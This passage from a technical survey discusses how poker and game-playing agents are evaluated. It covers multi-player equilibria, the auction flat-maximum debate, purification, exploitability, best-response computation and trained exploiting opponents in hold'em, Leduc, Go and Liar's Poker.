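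In that family, the first player always opens with a check. The second player then sometimes bluffs with a 1 or a 2. Let β be the higher of those two bluffing rates, which can be anything from 0 to 1/4. The table gives each player's average result in ninety-sixths of a chip per hand.

| Player | Equilibrium with β = 0 | Equilibrium with β = 1/4 | Policies from different equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
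| First | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Second | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Third | +4 | +5 | +5 |

The first two columns of results show that a player's expected winnings can differ between equilibria. The second player can transfer up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third by bluffing more, without changing its own expected winnings. The first player can't recover this loss, because at equilibrium no player gains by changing policy alone.

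In the last column, every player follows a policy from some equilibrium in the family, but the combination is not an equilibrium because the second player could gain 1/96 of a chip by switching to another policy. In some equilibria the third player bluffs with the 1 after two checks, and in others with the 2. A second player who expects bluffs with the 1 sometimes calls with the 2. But if the third player bluffs only with the 2, a second player who holds that card never faces a bluff, and the call always loses.

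*Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) studies an even smaller three-player game and finds that one player can again move profit between the other two when the pot is large enough. A simplified version of that game has three distinct equilibria. Even a perfect equilibrium policy for six-player poker would therefore lack the guarantee that protects a player in a two-player game.

### Large changes that cost little

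The family of policies in Kuhn poker depends on exact ties between actions. Two actions can also be nearly tied, and then a player can change frequencies a great deal for very little. If a player changes how often to choose between two actions in one situation, the cost per hand is

cost = chance of reaching the situation × change in frequency × difference in value

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium policy but calls bets with the queen 35 per cent of the time instead of a third. The first player then loses an average of 1.025 chips by betting a jack and 1 chip by checking it. If one first player checks every card and another plays identically except for betting every jack, their opening bet rates are zero and 33 per cent, but their average results differ by only 0.025 / 3, or about 0.008 chips per hand.

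Each policy would have to play roughly 190,000 hands before the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in their earnings shrank to the size of the difference itself. The difference in how often they bet would be obvious almost at once, because a player who bets every jack has less than a 1 per cent chance of going twelve hands without an opening bet. Two policies can therefore both earn very close to the equilibrium amount while betting at very different rates.

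Economists argued over the same problem in auctions. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose each bidder privately knows what the object is worth to them, and these values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If there are four bidders who care only about average profit, each bids three quarters of their value at equilibrium. But in laboratory experiments in the 1980s, James Cox, Vernon Smith and James Walker found that people persistently bid more than the equilibrium amount. They concluded that people dislike risk, since a higher bid is more likely to win but leaves a smaller profit.

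Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that experimenters had measured deviations in bids, when expected payoff was the more natural measure. For example, with four bidders and a maximum value of $10, a bidder with a value of $5 should bid $3.75, which wins one time in eight and earns an average of 15.6 cents. A bid of $4.25 wins 18 per cent of the time and earns an average of 13.6 cents, so bidding 50 cents too much costs only two cents on average. Harrison concluded that the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium model. His argument became known as the flat maximum critique, because the payoff curve is nearly flat around its highest point.

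Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) replied in a comment of the same title. They pointed out that Harrison had reported only median losses, and that a median bid has little chance of winning. They quoted the economist Daniel Friedman, who had noticed that Harrison's reasoning would treat the misbehaviour as negligible even if four or more people bid at random between zero and their own value. In one series of experiments, their subjects earned an average of $22.48 per experiment, compared with $48.42 under equilibrium bidding. However, this comparison seems to assume that everyone would have bid less. If only one person had bid less, that person would have gained a smaller amount.

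Cox and colleagues replied more persuasively with an experiment. If people strayed from equilibrium only because it cost them little, higher stakes should have brought them back. Cox and colleagues tripled the payoffs, and in later experiments Smith and Walker multiplied them by as much as 20, but people still bid too much.

Friedman raised another problem, which Grimm and Engelmann (2004) recount in *Overbidding in First Price Private Value Auctions Revisited*. In most of these experiments, bidding too much cost about as much as bidding too little, so flat payoffs alone could not explain why people erred in one direction. In the example above, bidding 50 cents too low costs about 1.4 cents, slightly less than bidding 50 cents too high.

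*Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) tested the idea with two auctions that had the same equilibrium bids but different costs for straying from them. People bid too much in both, but more often in the auction where overbidding cost less. Harrison was therefore right that costs affect how far people stray, though something else must explain why they bid too high rather than too low.

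The feedback people receive may influence which strategy they learn. Kagel and Levin (2008), in *Auctions*, describe an experiment by Neugebauer and Selten in which people bid repeatedly against computer opponents. Some people learned only whether they had won, and over 100 auctions 41 per cent of them bid above the equilibrium. Others also learned the winning bid whenever they lost, and 75 per cent of them bid above the equilibrium. The payoffs were the same in both groups. When different strategies earn nearly the same payoff, the way a player learns can strongly influence which one the player ends up using.

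### Bluffing without randomness

A player who never randomises can still bluff at the right rate if there are enough different hands. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Suppose that after the last card, 60 of the pairs a player might hold are too weak to win without a bluff, and the equilibrium strategy is to bluff with a third of them. One player could roll a die to bluff a third of the time with any of these pairs, while another could always bluff with 20 particular pairs and never with the other 40. An opponent who sees only the betting faces the same probability of a bluff from either player, because the cards are dealt at random.

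In a game with more cards than Kuhn poker, a deterministic DQN agent could match an equilibrium player's overall bluffing rate while playing almost every individual hand differently. This isn't possible in Kuhn poker because it has only one jack.

*Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, a player can replace any randomised policy with a particular deterministic one without appreciably changing anyone's average payoff, whatever the other players do. In *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta prove a related result for players who still randomise. There are always near-equilibrium policies that mix only a few complete plans, and the number of plans needed grows with the logarithm of the number available.

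In real poker, the substitution is not always exact, because a player's cards carry information about the opponent's. If a player bluffs only when holding the ace of spades, an opponent who has that card knows that the bet is not a bluff. Over a long match, an opponent who sees the cards at the end of hands can also learn which ones the player bluffs with. Comparing only overall betting rates would not reveal this difference between the two players.

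### Purification and thresholding

In *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012) tested two ways of removing randomness from computed policies. *Purification* makes the player always take the most probable action in each situation. If the computed policy bets 51 per cent of the time and checks 49 per cent, the purified policy always bets. *Thresholding* removes only actions whose probability falls below a chosen limit and scales up the rest. With a limit of 0.15, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

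In theory, purification can make a policy exploitable. Purifying the second player's equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker produces a player who never bluffs with the jack and never calls with the queen. Against a first player at equilibrium, this player still wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, because bluffing with the jack would earn the same on average as checking, and calling with the queen the same as folding. But a first player who knows about the change can bluff with every jack and fold every queen to a bet, and the purified player then loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand.

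Ganzfried and colleagues had a practical reason to try it anyway. A policy computed from an abstraction might give an action a small probability only because the abstraction was crude or the algorithm had not fully converged.

Ganzfried and colleagues first generated 1.5 million random games in which each player had four options. For each game, they computed an equilibrium of a reduced version with three options per player, then played it against an equilibrium of the full game. Purifying the first player's policy improved the result in 17 per cent of games, worsened it in 11 per cent and left it unchanged in 71 per cent. They prove one reason the result is so often unchanged. If the computed policy uses only actions that the full equilibrium also uses, those actions are all worth the same against the equilibrium opponent, so it doesn't matter which one the player picks.

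Next they played 24 policies from abstractions of Leduc hold'em against an equilibrium opponent. Purification improved 19 of them, and the smallest loss by any policy fell from 43.8 to 1.86 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The five policies it hurt all came from abstractions in which at least one player could not tell a jack from a king before the public card appeared.

The researchers also entered two programs in the no-limit hold'em events of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs used the same abstraction and equilibrium-finding algorithm and differed only in the last step, where one used purification and the other used thresholding with a limit of 0.15. The purified program beat the thresholded one by 80 mbb/g and did better than it against all but one of the other entrants. The purified program also won the event that ranked programs by total winnings.

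The purified program may have been easier to exploit, but few of its opponents were designed to exploit weaknesses. Of the 17 programs in the competition whose makers described how they worked, 15 played a fixed policy and only two were designed to adapt to their opponents. At least one entry, PULPO, did not randomise at all.

For limit hold'em, where exact calculation was possible, Ganzfried and colleagues also report how much a perfect opponent could win from two programs after different amounts of rounding. The programs were their own GS6 and the University of Alberta's Hyperborean.

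| Treatment | GS6 (mbb/g) | Hyperborean (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 326 | 244 |
| Threshold of 0.15 | 318 | 259 |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 335 | 278 |
| Purification | 350 | 437 |

Any amount of rounding, including full purification, made GS6 harder to exploit, while each increase in rounding made Hyperborean easier to exploit. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that Hyperborean used a finer abstraction, so more of its small probabilities were there for a good reason.

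## Exploitability: performance against the worst opponent

A policy's exploitability depends only on its result against the opponent that does best against it. Unlike a match result, it does not change with the choice of opponent or the luck of the cards. In a small enough game, a program can calculate it exactly without playing a hand.

### The formula

For a policy in one seat, the formula is

exploitability = game value for that seat − average result against a best response

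Under the equilibrium policy with α = 1/3, the first player in Kuhn poker bets every king and a third of jacks. Suppose the player follows this policy but bluffs too often, betting half of jacks. Against an equilibrium opponent, the player still averages −1/18 of a chip per hand. Against a best response, the average falls to −1/9. The exploitability is therefore −1/18 − (−1/9), or 1/18 of a chip per hand.

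Poker players take turns in the two seats, so researchers usually average over both:

exploitability = (best response's winnings against the first-seat policy + best response's winnings against the second-seat policy) / 2

The game value cancels out because one seat's value is the negative of the other's. This is useful in large games, where the value may be unknown. If the player in the example follows the equilibrium policy in the second seat, the two best responses win 1/9 and −1/18, and the player's exploitability is their average, 1/36.

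Some researchers report the sum for the two seats, called NashConv, instead of the average. The games library OpenSpiel uses NashConv, according to *StratFormer* (2026), which halves it to get the figure per player. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gives the same number as the two-seat formula because the players' current results cancel out. All these versions equal zero only when the two policies form an equilibrium.

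### Computing a best response

To find a best response, a program goes through the game tree, which contains every possible deal and sequence of bets. On the way down, it tracks a reach probability for each hand the opponent might hold, which here means the probability that the cards and the opponent's own actions lead to that point. At the end of each line of play, it multiplies the payoff against each hand by that hand's reach probability and adds up the results. On the way back up, it picks the action with the highest total at each of the responder's information sets and adds the branches together where chance or the opponent acts.

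The table shows the calculation for the second player in Kuhn poker, against the first player who bets half the time with a jack. This first player never bets with a queen, and after checking with one, calls a bet two times in three. The values are in chips and already include the reach probabilities.

| Responder's card | First player's action | First player's possible cards (reach probability) | Value of checking or folding | Value of betting or calling |
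|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bet | King (1/6) | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Jack | Check | Queen (1/6) | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen | Bet | Jack (1/12), king (1/6) | −1/4 | −1/6 |
| Queen | Check | Jack (1/12) | +1/12 | +1/12 |
| King | Bet | Jack (1/12) | −1/12 | +1/6 |
| King | Check | Jack (1/12), queen (1/6) | +1/4 | +13/36 |

The better values in each row add up to 1/9. The second player needs to change the equilibrium policy in only one way, by calling every bet with a queen instead of one in three.

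The program must add up the values for all the opponent's possible cards before it chooses an action, because the responder cannot tell those deals apart. In longer games, the program works out the last decisions first, then uses their values to make the earlier ones.

### Limit hold'em in 76 processor-days

This method visits each game state only once, but limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, according to *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011). A computer that examined three billion states per second would need ten years. The paper presents a faster method that computes the exact answer in 76 days on a single processor.

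Johanson and colleagues got their largest speedup by looking up the opponent's policy once for all of the responder's possible hands, of which there are up to 1,326, where the ordinary method looks it up again for each hand. This works because the opponent can't see the responder's cards, so the opponent's reach probabilities don't depend on them, except that the two players can't hold the same card. The faster method goes through the *public tree*, which contains only the bets and shared cards that an onlooker would see. It carries a list of the opponent's reach probabilities down the tree and brings back a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

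The second speedup came at the end of the hand. With five public cards on the table, each player could hold any of 1,081 pairs of cards, so checking every possible hand against every opposing hand takes more than a million comparisons. Because only the order of the hands matters, the program instead sorts them by strength and works upward, keeping running totals of the probability that the opponent holds a weaker, equal or stronger hand. It then subtracts the hands that contain either of the responder's cards, and adds back the one hand that contains both, because it has subtracted that hand twice. This method was 7.7 times faster than comparing every hand with every other.

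Third, suits are interchangeable until other cards distinguish them. If a policy treats equivalent suits alike, the program needs to examine only one version of each situation, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. Finally, the researchers split the game into 24,570 parts that could run in parallel. Each part took about four and a half minutes, so 72 processors could finish in just over a day.

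### The 2010 computer poker competition

Johanson and colleagues first measured the exploitability of some trivial strategies for comparison. Always folding is exploitable for 750 mbb/g, always calling for 1,163, and always raising for 3,698. They then measured seven programs from the limit hold'em events of the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with their makers' cooperation. In his thesis, *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2016), Johanson added results against two more of the programs. The figures below are in mbb/g, and the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

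| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Result against Hyperborean.IRO | Result against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | – | +2 ± 4 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | +3 ± 4 | +9 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | +3 ± 6 | +1 ± 5 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | +3 ± 4 | +7 ± 5 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | −31 ± 5 | −32 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | −2 ± 4 | – | 399 |
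| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −70 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the event that repeatedly eliminated the weakest program. Four others came within 10 mbb/g of it head to head, a small gap given that professionals aim to win at least 50. Yet the exploitability of those four ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO but was more than twice as exploitable.

Players with similar exploitability could also get different results. GS6 was only slightly more exploitable than Rockhopper but lost to it by 37 mbb/g. PULPO was much more exploitable than GS6 but beat it by 32 mbb/g.

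PULPO also won the bankroll event, which ranked programs by total winnings. Unlike the other programs in the table, it wasn't designed to approximate an equilibrium. According to Johanson and colleagues, its fixed, non-random policy made it more exploitable but let it win more against weak opponents. This fits the match results, in which PULPO won 125 mbb/g against Littlerock, compared with 77 for Rockhopper and 70 for Hyperborean.IRO.

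The two measures do constrain each other in one direction. No opponent can win more from an agent, averaged over both seats, than the agent's exploitability. Littlerock's loss to PULPO therefore proves that Littlerock was exploitable for about 125 mbb/g or more, though the true figure was over three times as high. For two agents A and B,

−(exploitability of A) ≤ average result of A against B ≤ exploitability of B

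In a match between Hyperborean.IRO and Rockhopper, this allows any result from a loss of 135 mbb/g for Hyperborean.IRO to a win of 300 mbb/g. If both agents are exploitable for only 1 mbb/g, neither can win by more than 1 mbb/g. Two agents with very low exploitability must therefore get nearly equal results against each other, but two agents can also play nearly even when one is much more exploitable than the other.

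Johanson measured the exploitability of four programs from the 2012 competition. The least exploitable, Slumbot at 91 mbb/g, also won both the elimination event and the bankroll event.

### Cepheus

Researchers used exploitability to measure how far they were from solving limit hold'em. In 2012, Johanson and his colleagues computed a policy that was exploitable for about 27 mbb/g. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues lowered this to 0.986 mbb/g with a program called Cepheus, described in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*. They ran CFR+ for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

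CFR normally has to average its policies to approach an equilibrium, but Bowling and colleagues kept the policies from the final cycle of CFR+. They had noticed that these final policies also regularly approached an equilibrium, and they measured the average as more exploitable than the final policies.

They call the game "essentially" solved because a small weakness remains. To decide how small was small enough, they imagined a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. If the standard deviation of one hand is 5 big blinds, or 5,000 mbb, the threshold is

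1.64 × 5,000 / √61,320,000 ≈ 1.05 mbb/g

A person who perfectly played the best response to a policy with this exploitability would still have a one in 20 chance of finishing behind.

The same calculation also bounds the value of the game. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g as the dealer against any opponent, and in the other seat it holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g, so the game's value for the dealer lies between those figures. Half the gap, about 1 mbb/g, is Cepheus's exploitability averaged over the two seats.

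### Opponents who can't find the worst case

In limit hold'em, an opponent would have to know a player's whole policy and then carry out 76 processor-days of calculation to find the best response to it. Johanson and colleagues thought that an opponent who didn't know Hyperborean.IRO's policy in advance was unlikely to win the full 135 mbb/g from it.

Davis and colleagues criticize exploitability more generally, because it measures how much a policy can lose but not how easily an opponent can find a way to make it lose that much. They compare two hypothetical policies with the same maximum loss, and therefore the same exploitability. One loses that amount whenever the opponent takes a particular first action, so an opponent could discover the weakness by accident. The other loses it only if the opponent also makes the one right choice at every later decision. The first policy is much more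 likely to lose that much in practice.

They also cite an experiment by Kevin Waugh, who played a pool of Leduc hold'em policies against one another. He ranked them first by their average winnings against the whole pool, and then by repeatedly removing the policy with the worst result. Exploitability had a correlation of only 0.15 with the first ranking and 0.30 with the second, so it accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the first and 9 per cent in the second.

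The policies in Waugh's pool were fixed, so none of them searched for an opponent's weaknesses. They won mainly when opponents made errors that lost chips even to a player who wasn't trying to exploit them. Waugh also measured the most that each policy could lose to an equilibrium opponent, which had a correlation of 0.84 with the first ranking and 0.87 with the second. In a field of fixed policies, the chips a player loses through such errors matter more than the chips it could lose to an opponent that exploits it perfectly.

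A less exploitable policy can do worse in matches. Johanson's thesis describes CFR-BR, a version of CFR that trains one player, restricted to an abstraction, against an opponent that plays best responses in the full game through most of the hand. CFR-BR finds the least exploitable policy that the abstraction can express. In one abstraction of limit hold'em, ordinary CFR produced a policy exploitable for 305 mbb/g and CFR-BR produced one exploitable for about 93. In another abstraction, the figures were 289 and 61. But the CFR-BR policies lost to the ordinary CFR policies from the same abstraction by 17 to 26 mbb/g. They also did worse than the ordinary policies against a program that used an abstraction a hundred times larger.

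This is because the two methods optimize against different opponents. Ordinary CFR finds an equilibrium of the simplified game, so its policy cannot lose on average to another policy from that game. CFR-BR gives up some chips against those policies to protect against plays that the simplified game leaves out, which few competitors are likely to find.

The mismatch doesn't appear in every comparison. Rudolph and colleagues compared several learning algorithms in other games and found a similar pattern in head-to-head results and exploitability scores. Some of those algorithms were uncompetitive on both measures, whereas the leading poker programs of 2010 performed similarly in head-to-head play.

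### Testing with weaker responders

Davis and colleagues proposed adding opponents that try to exploit a policy but don't always succeed. They produce these opponents with a *response function*, which takes a policy and returns an opponent's policy. The score is the original policy's average result against that opponent. This score contains the same information as exploitability if the function always returns a best response, and it is an ordinary match result if the function always returns the same opponent.

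They recommend using several response functions of different strength. Suppose three policies have the same exploitability but are easy, moderately hard and very hard to exploit. A strong responder might fully exploit the first two and not separate them, while a weak one might exploit only the first and not separate the other two. Using both responders would distinguish all three.

Davis and colleagues ran an experiment in Leduc hold'em using UCT, a search method that learns which actions work by trying them in many simulated hands. A UCT responder plays at random with no simulations and approaches a best response as the number of simulations grows. They trained policies with CFR against UCT responders, building a new responder to the current policy in every cycle. They trained a separate policy for each number of simulations, including 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. For comparison, they computed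 a near-equilibrium policy that was exploitable for only 0.002 bets per game. They then trained new UCT responders against each finished policy and averaged the results over 100 runs.

The specially trained policies earned more than the near-equilibrium policy against any UCT responder that had no more simulations than the responders used in training. They lost only a little to the near-equilibrium policy. But they were highly exploitable, and responders with many more simulations exploited them. These policies would look poor if judged by exploitability alone, even though weaker opponents that looked for their weaknesses could not profit from them.

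This is good evidence that a policy's exploitability differs from how difficult it is to exploit. It is weaker evidence that these policies are hard to exploit in general, because Davis and colleagues trained and tested them against the same kind of responder. Another search method using a similar amount of computation might find weaknesses that UCT misses.

They also prove that this kind of training works for response functions they call "pretty-good". A response function is pretty-good if the responder always earns at least as much by responding to the policy a player actually uses as by mistakenly responding to a different one. UCT does not meet this condition, so the only evidence that the method works with UCT is the experiment.

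### The case for the worst-case measure

Exploitability limits an agent's average loss to any opponent, including those nobody has built yet, which no set of test opponents can do. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) calls a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. When an agent departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent, ε then limits how much it can lose on average if its beliefs about that opponent are wrong.

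An agent can also score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their peculiar flaws, even if it has serious flaws of its own. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives this as its reason for measuring exploitability. PULPO's bankroll win is a mild example of the problem, since it depended on having weak programs among its opponents.

Exploitability also ranks agents without the cycles that head-to-head results can produce, because each agent has a single number that doesn't depend on the others.

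The argument that opponents won't know the policy is strongest when a program plays a short match and its makers keep it private, and weaker if an opponent can play millions of hands against a copy. Match results are more direct evidence for comparing programs in a particular competition, but exploitability is better for deciding whether a program would be safe against an unknown opponent.

An exact measure of exploitability also lets researchers find faults that matches would easily miss. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR on two abstractions of limit hold'em and measured the policies' exploitability in the full game during training. It fell quickly at first, then slowly rose, even though the policies kept getting closer to equilibrium in the simplified games. The extra training fitted the policies to details of the abstractions that the full game did not share.

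### Equal exploitability, different weaknesses

Exploitability is a single number, so it cannot identify which mistakes a policy makes. The Kuhn poker player who bets half of jacks is exploitable for 1/18 of a chip per hand in the first seat because he bets them too often. A player who follows the same policy but never bets a jack is exploitable for the same amount because he bets them too rarely. The table shows the first player's average result against two opponents who follow the equilibrium policy except when they hold a queen and face a bet.

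| First player's policy | Against an opponent who always calls with the queen | Against an opponent who always folds the queen | First-seat exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets a jack | +1/18 | −1/9 | 1/18 |
| Bets a third of jacks (equilibrium) | −1/18 | −1/18 | 0 |
| Bets half of jacks | −1/9 | −1/36 | 1/18 |

In this game, the best response to the player who never bluffs is to fold every queen, and the best response to the player who bluffs too much is to call with every queen. Each strategy is wrong against the other player, and always calling with the queen even loses chips to the player who never bluffs. The best response itself is therefore more informative than the amount it wins.

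A larger example is Polaris, a poker program that played professionals in 2008. Its makers wanted it to switch between styles, so they computed some of its policies from versions of the game with altered payoffs. The policy called Pink used the normal payoffs. Orange received a 7 per cent bonus whenever it won a hand, and Peach received the bonus only when the opponent folded. The bonuses were meant to make play more aggressive. Although the three policies were designed to play differently, Johanson and colleagues found them almost equally exploitable in the real game, at 235 mbb/g for Pink, 227 for Orange and 228 for Peach.

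Low exploitability can also hide large mistakes in rare situations. If a best response can bring about a situation only once in 10,000 hands, an error there that loses one big blind adds only 0.1 mbb/g to exploitability.

Even zero exploitability doesn't identify a single policy. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. As the dealer, Cepheus opens by just calling the big blind only 0.06 per cent of the time, which supports the conventional advice to raise or fold. But Bowling and colleagues note that other equilibria may play differently. Cepheus's exploitability of about 1 mbb/g doesn't rule out an equally strong program that calls more often.

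## Estimating exploitability in games too large to search

Calculating exploitability exactly took 76 processor-days for limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰, according to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). If the calculation time grew in proportion to the number of decision points, no-limit would take 10¹⁴⁶ times as long. The board game Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022).

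Researchers instead build an attacker, which is an opponent designed to exploit one particular agent, and measure how much it wins.

### Why an attacker gives only a lower bound

Exploitability is what the best possible opponent wins. An attacker is only one possible opponent, so if it takes both seats equally often,

attacker's average winnings ≤ exploitability

The first player in Kuhn poker who bets half of their jacks is exploitable for 1/18 of a chip per hand in that seat. An attacker who plays the equilibrium policy, but calls bets with the queen two times in three, reduces this player's average to −1/12. That is 1/36 below the game value, so the attacker finds half of the exploitability. An attacker who folds every queen finds none of it, because the player then averages −1/36, which is better than the game value.

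Exploitability is never negative, so an attacker that loses on average provides no information about how exploitable the agent is. A winning attacker's result needs a margin of error, like any other match result.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling's attacker, local best response, requires no training, but it needs access to the agent's policy to look up how the agent would act with each of the 1,326 possible hands.

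The attacker begins each hand by treating every holding the agent could have, given the attacker's own cards, as equally likely. Each time the agent acts, the attacker updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the chance that the agent would act that way with that holding, then rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose the attacker holds the queen in Kuhn poker, and the agent is the player from the example above, who bets every king and half of jacks. The jack and king start at 1/2 each. If the agent bets, multiplying gives 1/4 for the jack and 1/2 for the king, and rescaling gives 1/3 and 2/3.

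The attacker then values each action as if both players would check or call for the rest of the hand. Folding counts as zero, and

value of calling = chance of winning × pot − chance of losing × cost of calling

With the queen, this is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1, or +1/3 of a chip, so the attacker calls.

For a bet, the attacker also works out how often the agent would fold, and which hands the agent would still hold if it didn't. When there is nothing to call first,

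value of betting = chance of a fold × pot + chance of no fold × [chance of winning × (pot + bet) − chance of losing × bet]

Suppose the attacker holds the king and the same player checks. The player now has the queen with probability 2/3 and the jack with probability 1/3. The player would fold every jack and a third of queens to a bet, or 5/9 of the time overall. Checking wins the pot of 2 chips. Betting is worth 5/9 × 2 + 4/9 × 3, or about 2.44 chips, so the attacker bets.

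Both choices match the true best response, because in the second seat of Kuhn poker the hand ends right after the agent's reply. In longer games the attacker's assumption is wrong, so the attacker wins fewer chips than it could. Lisý and Bowling tested local best response in no-limit hold'em against an agent that calls every bet, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait for the last public card and then bet everything if the hand is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earned only 34, because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed a half, even with cards still to come. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two rounds, it earned 49.

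The same assumption, that no bet will follow, prevents local best response from planning a trap. Against an agent that bets whenever its opponent checks, a player with a strong hand should often check and wait for the bet. Local best response leaves that bet out when it calculates the value of checking.

### Competition programs and DeepStack

Lisý and Bowling ran the test on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Two were versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and the others were Slumbot and Act1, which finished second and third in 2016. All four used policies computed from abstractions. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/g for different choices of bet size, and for attacks that began immediately or only in the last two rounds.

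| Attacker's bets | Rounds attacked | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Every figure is a lower bound on a program's exploitability, so the highest one for each program is the most informative. Allowing for sampling error, every program was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times the exploitability of an agent that always folds. Yet in matches between the top three programs of 2016, no program won by more than 24 mbb/g. Act1 has the lowest bound of the four, but it lost its match with Slumbot.

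Most of the programs' losses came from grouping hands together. The attacker won nearly as much when it used only pot-sized and all-in bets, which the programs had almost certainly included in their calculations, as when it used 56 bet sizes.

Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group hands but had computed replies only to pot-sized and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds. When the attacker used only those bets in the last two rounds, it lost 536 mbb/g. A full best response using the same bets wins 90 mbb/g, so the test had missed a weakness. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

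Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack, which recalculates its play during the hand, with local best response. The attacker lost by more than 350 mbb/g in every setting, including one with the 56 bet sizes. They concluded that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than the competition programs or finding its weaknesses would take a deeper search. The result is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws that made the other programs so easy to exploit, but it sets no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

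### Training an attacker

Once an agent's policy is frozen, playing against it is a one-player problem, and an attacker can learn a best response by reinforcement learning. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) combined this learning with search in *Approximate Exploitability*. Before each action, their attacker simulates many ways the game could continue. It samples the agent's hidden cards using probabilities from Bayes' rule and looks up the agent's replies in the frozen policy. A neural network estimates the value of the position where each simulation stops, which replaces the assumption that everyone checks and calls to the end. The network learns from the results of games and from the actions that ranked highest in the search.

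Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker on agents whose exploitability they could compute. Against rough approximations of equilibrium in seven small games, it found between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the exact exploitability. It also won 47.9 big blinds per hand against a simple no-limit agent that calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise, compared with 24.4 for local best response, an older method.

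The learned attacker won 1,259 mbb/g against a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response, a simple rule that takes less computation, won less than that when it attacked from the first round, but won 4,020 mbb/g when it waited until the last two rounds. Comparing the learned attacker's result against Slumbot with local best response's result against Act1 would make Slumbot look much harder to exploit, even though local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

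The time an attacker takes to learn can also distinguish agents that are about equally exploitable. In Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against an agent that always folds and against a policy from seven cycles of CFR+. The two targets have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ policy.

In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two agents that they had trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play algorithm for board games. The agents differed in how they learned to judge positions. The weaker agent won 23 per cent of its games against the stronger one, but the attacker beat the weaker agent about 20 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 40 per cent. They took this as a sign that the stronger agent was more exploitable. However, neither figure proves any weakness, because an attacker that plays both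 colours equally and wins fewer than half its games loses on average.

The attacker then did much better when it trained first against an agent that ran one simulation per move, with the number raised in stages to 800. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the same graph as 90 per cent against an agent without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations, but even the lower figure proves that the agent has a weakness. The earlier results of 20 and 40 per cent had therefore depended heavily on how the attacker was trained.

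### Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used attackers without search to track the progress of their agent, Solly. Solly plays Liar's Poker, in which each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. Each bid must be higher than the last, and bidding ends when all the other players challenge the latest bid. The bidder then wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was correct and pays each one unit if it was not. In the version they studied most closely, three players hold three digits each, and every digit is a 1, 2 or 3.

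Solly learned by self-play, using a method that approaches equilibrium in two-player games but isn't guaranteed to with three players. Dewey and colleagues froze copies of Solly from different stages of training and trained DQN attackers against each one for a million steps. They trained one attacker for each seat, with two frozen copies of Solly playing the other seats.

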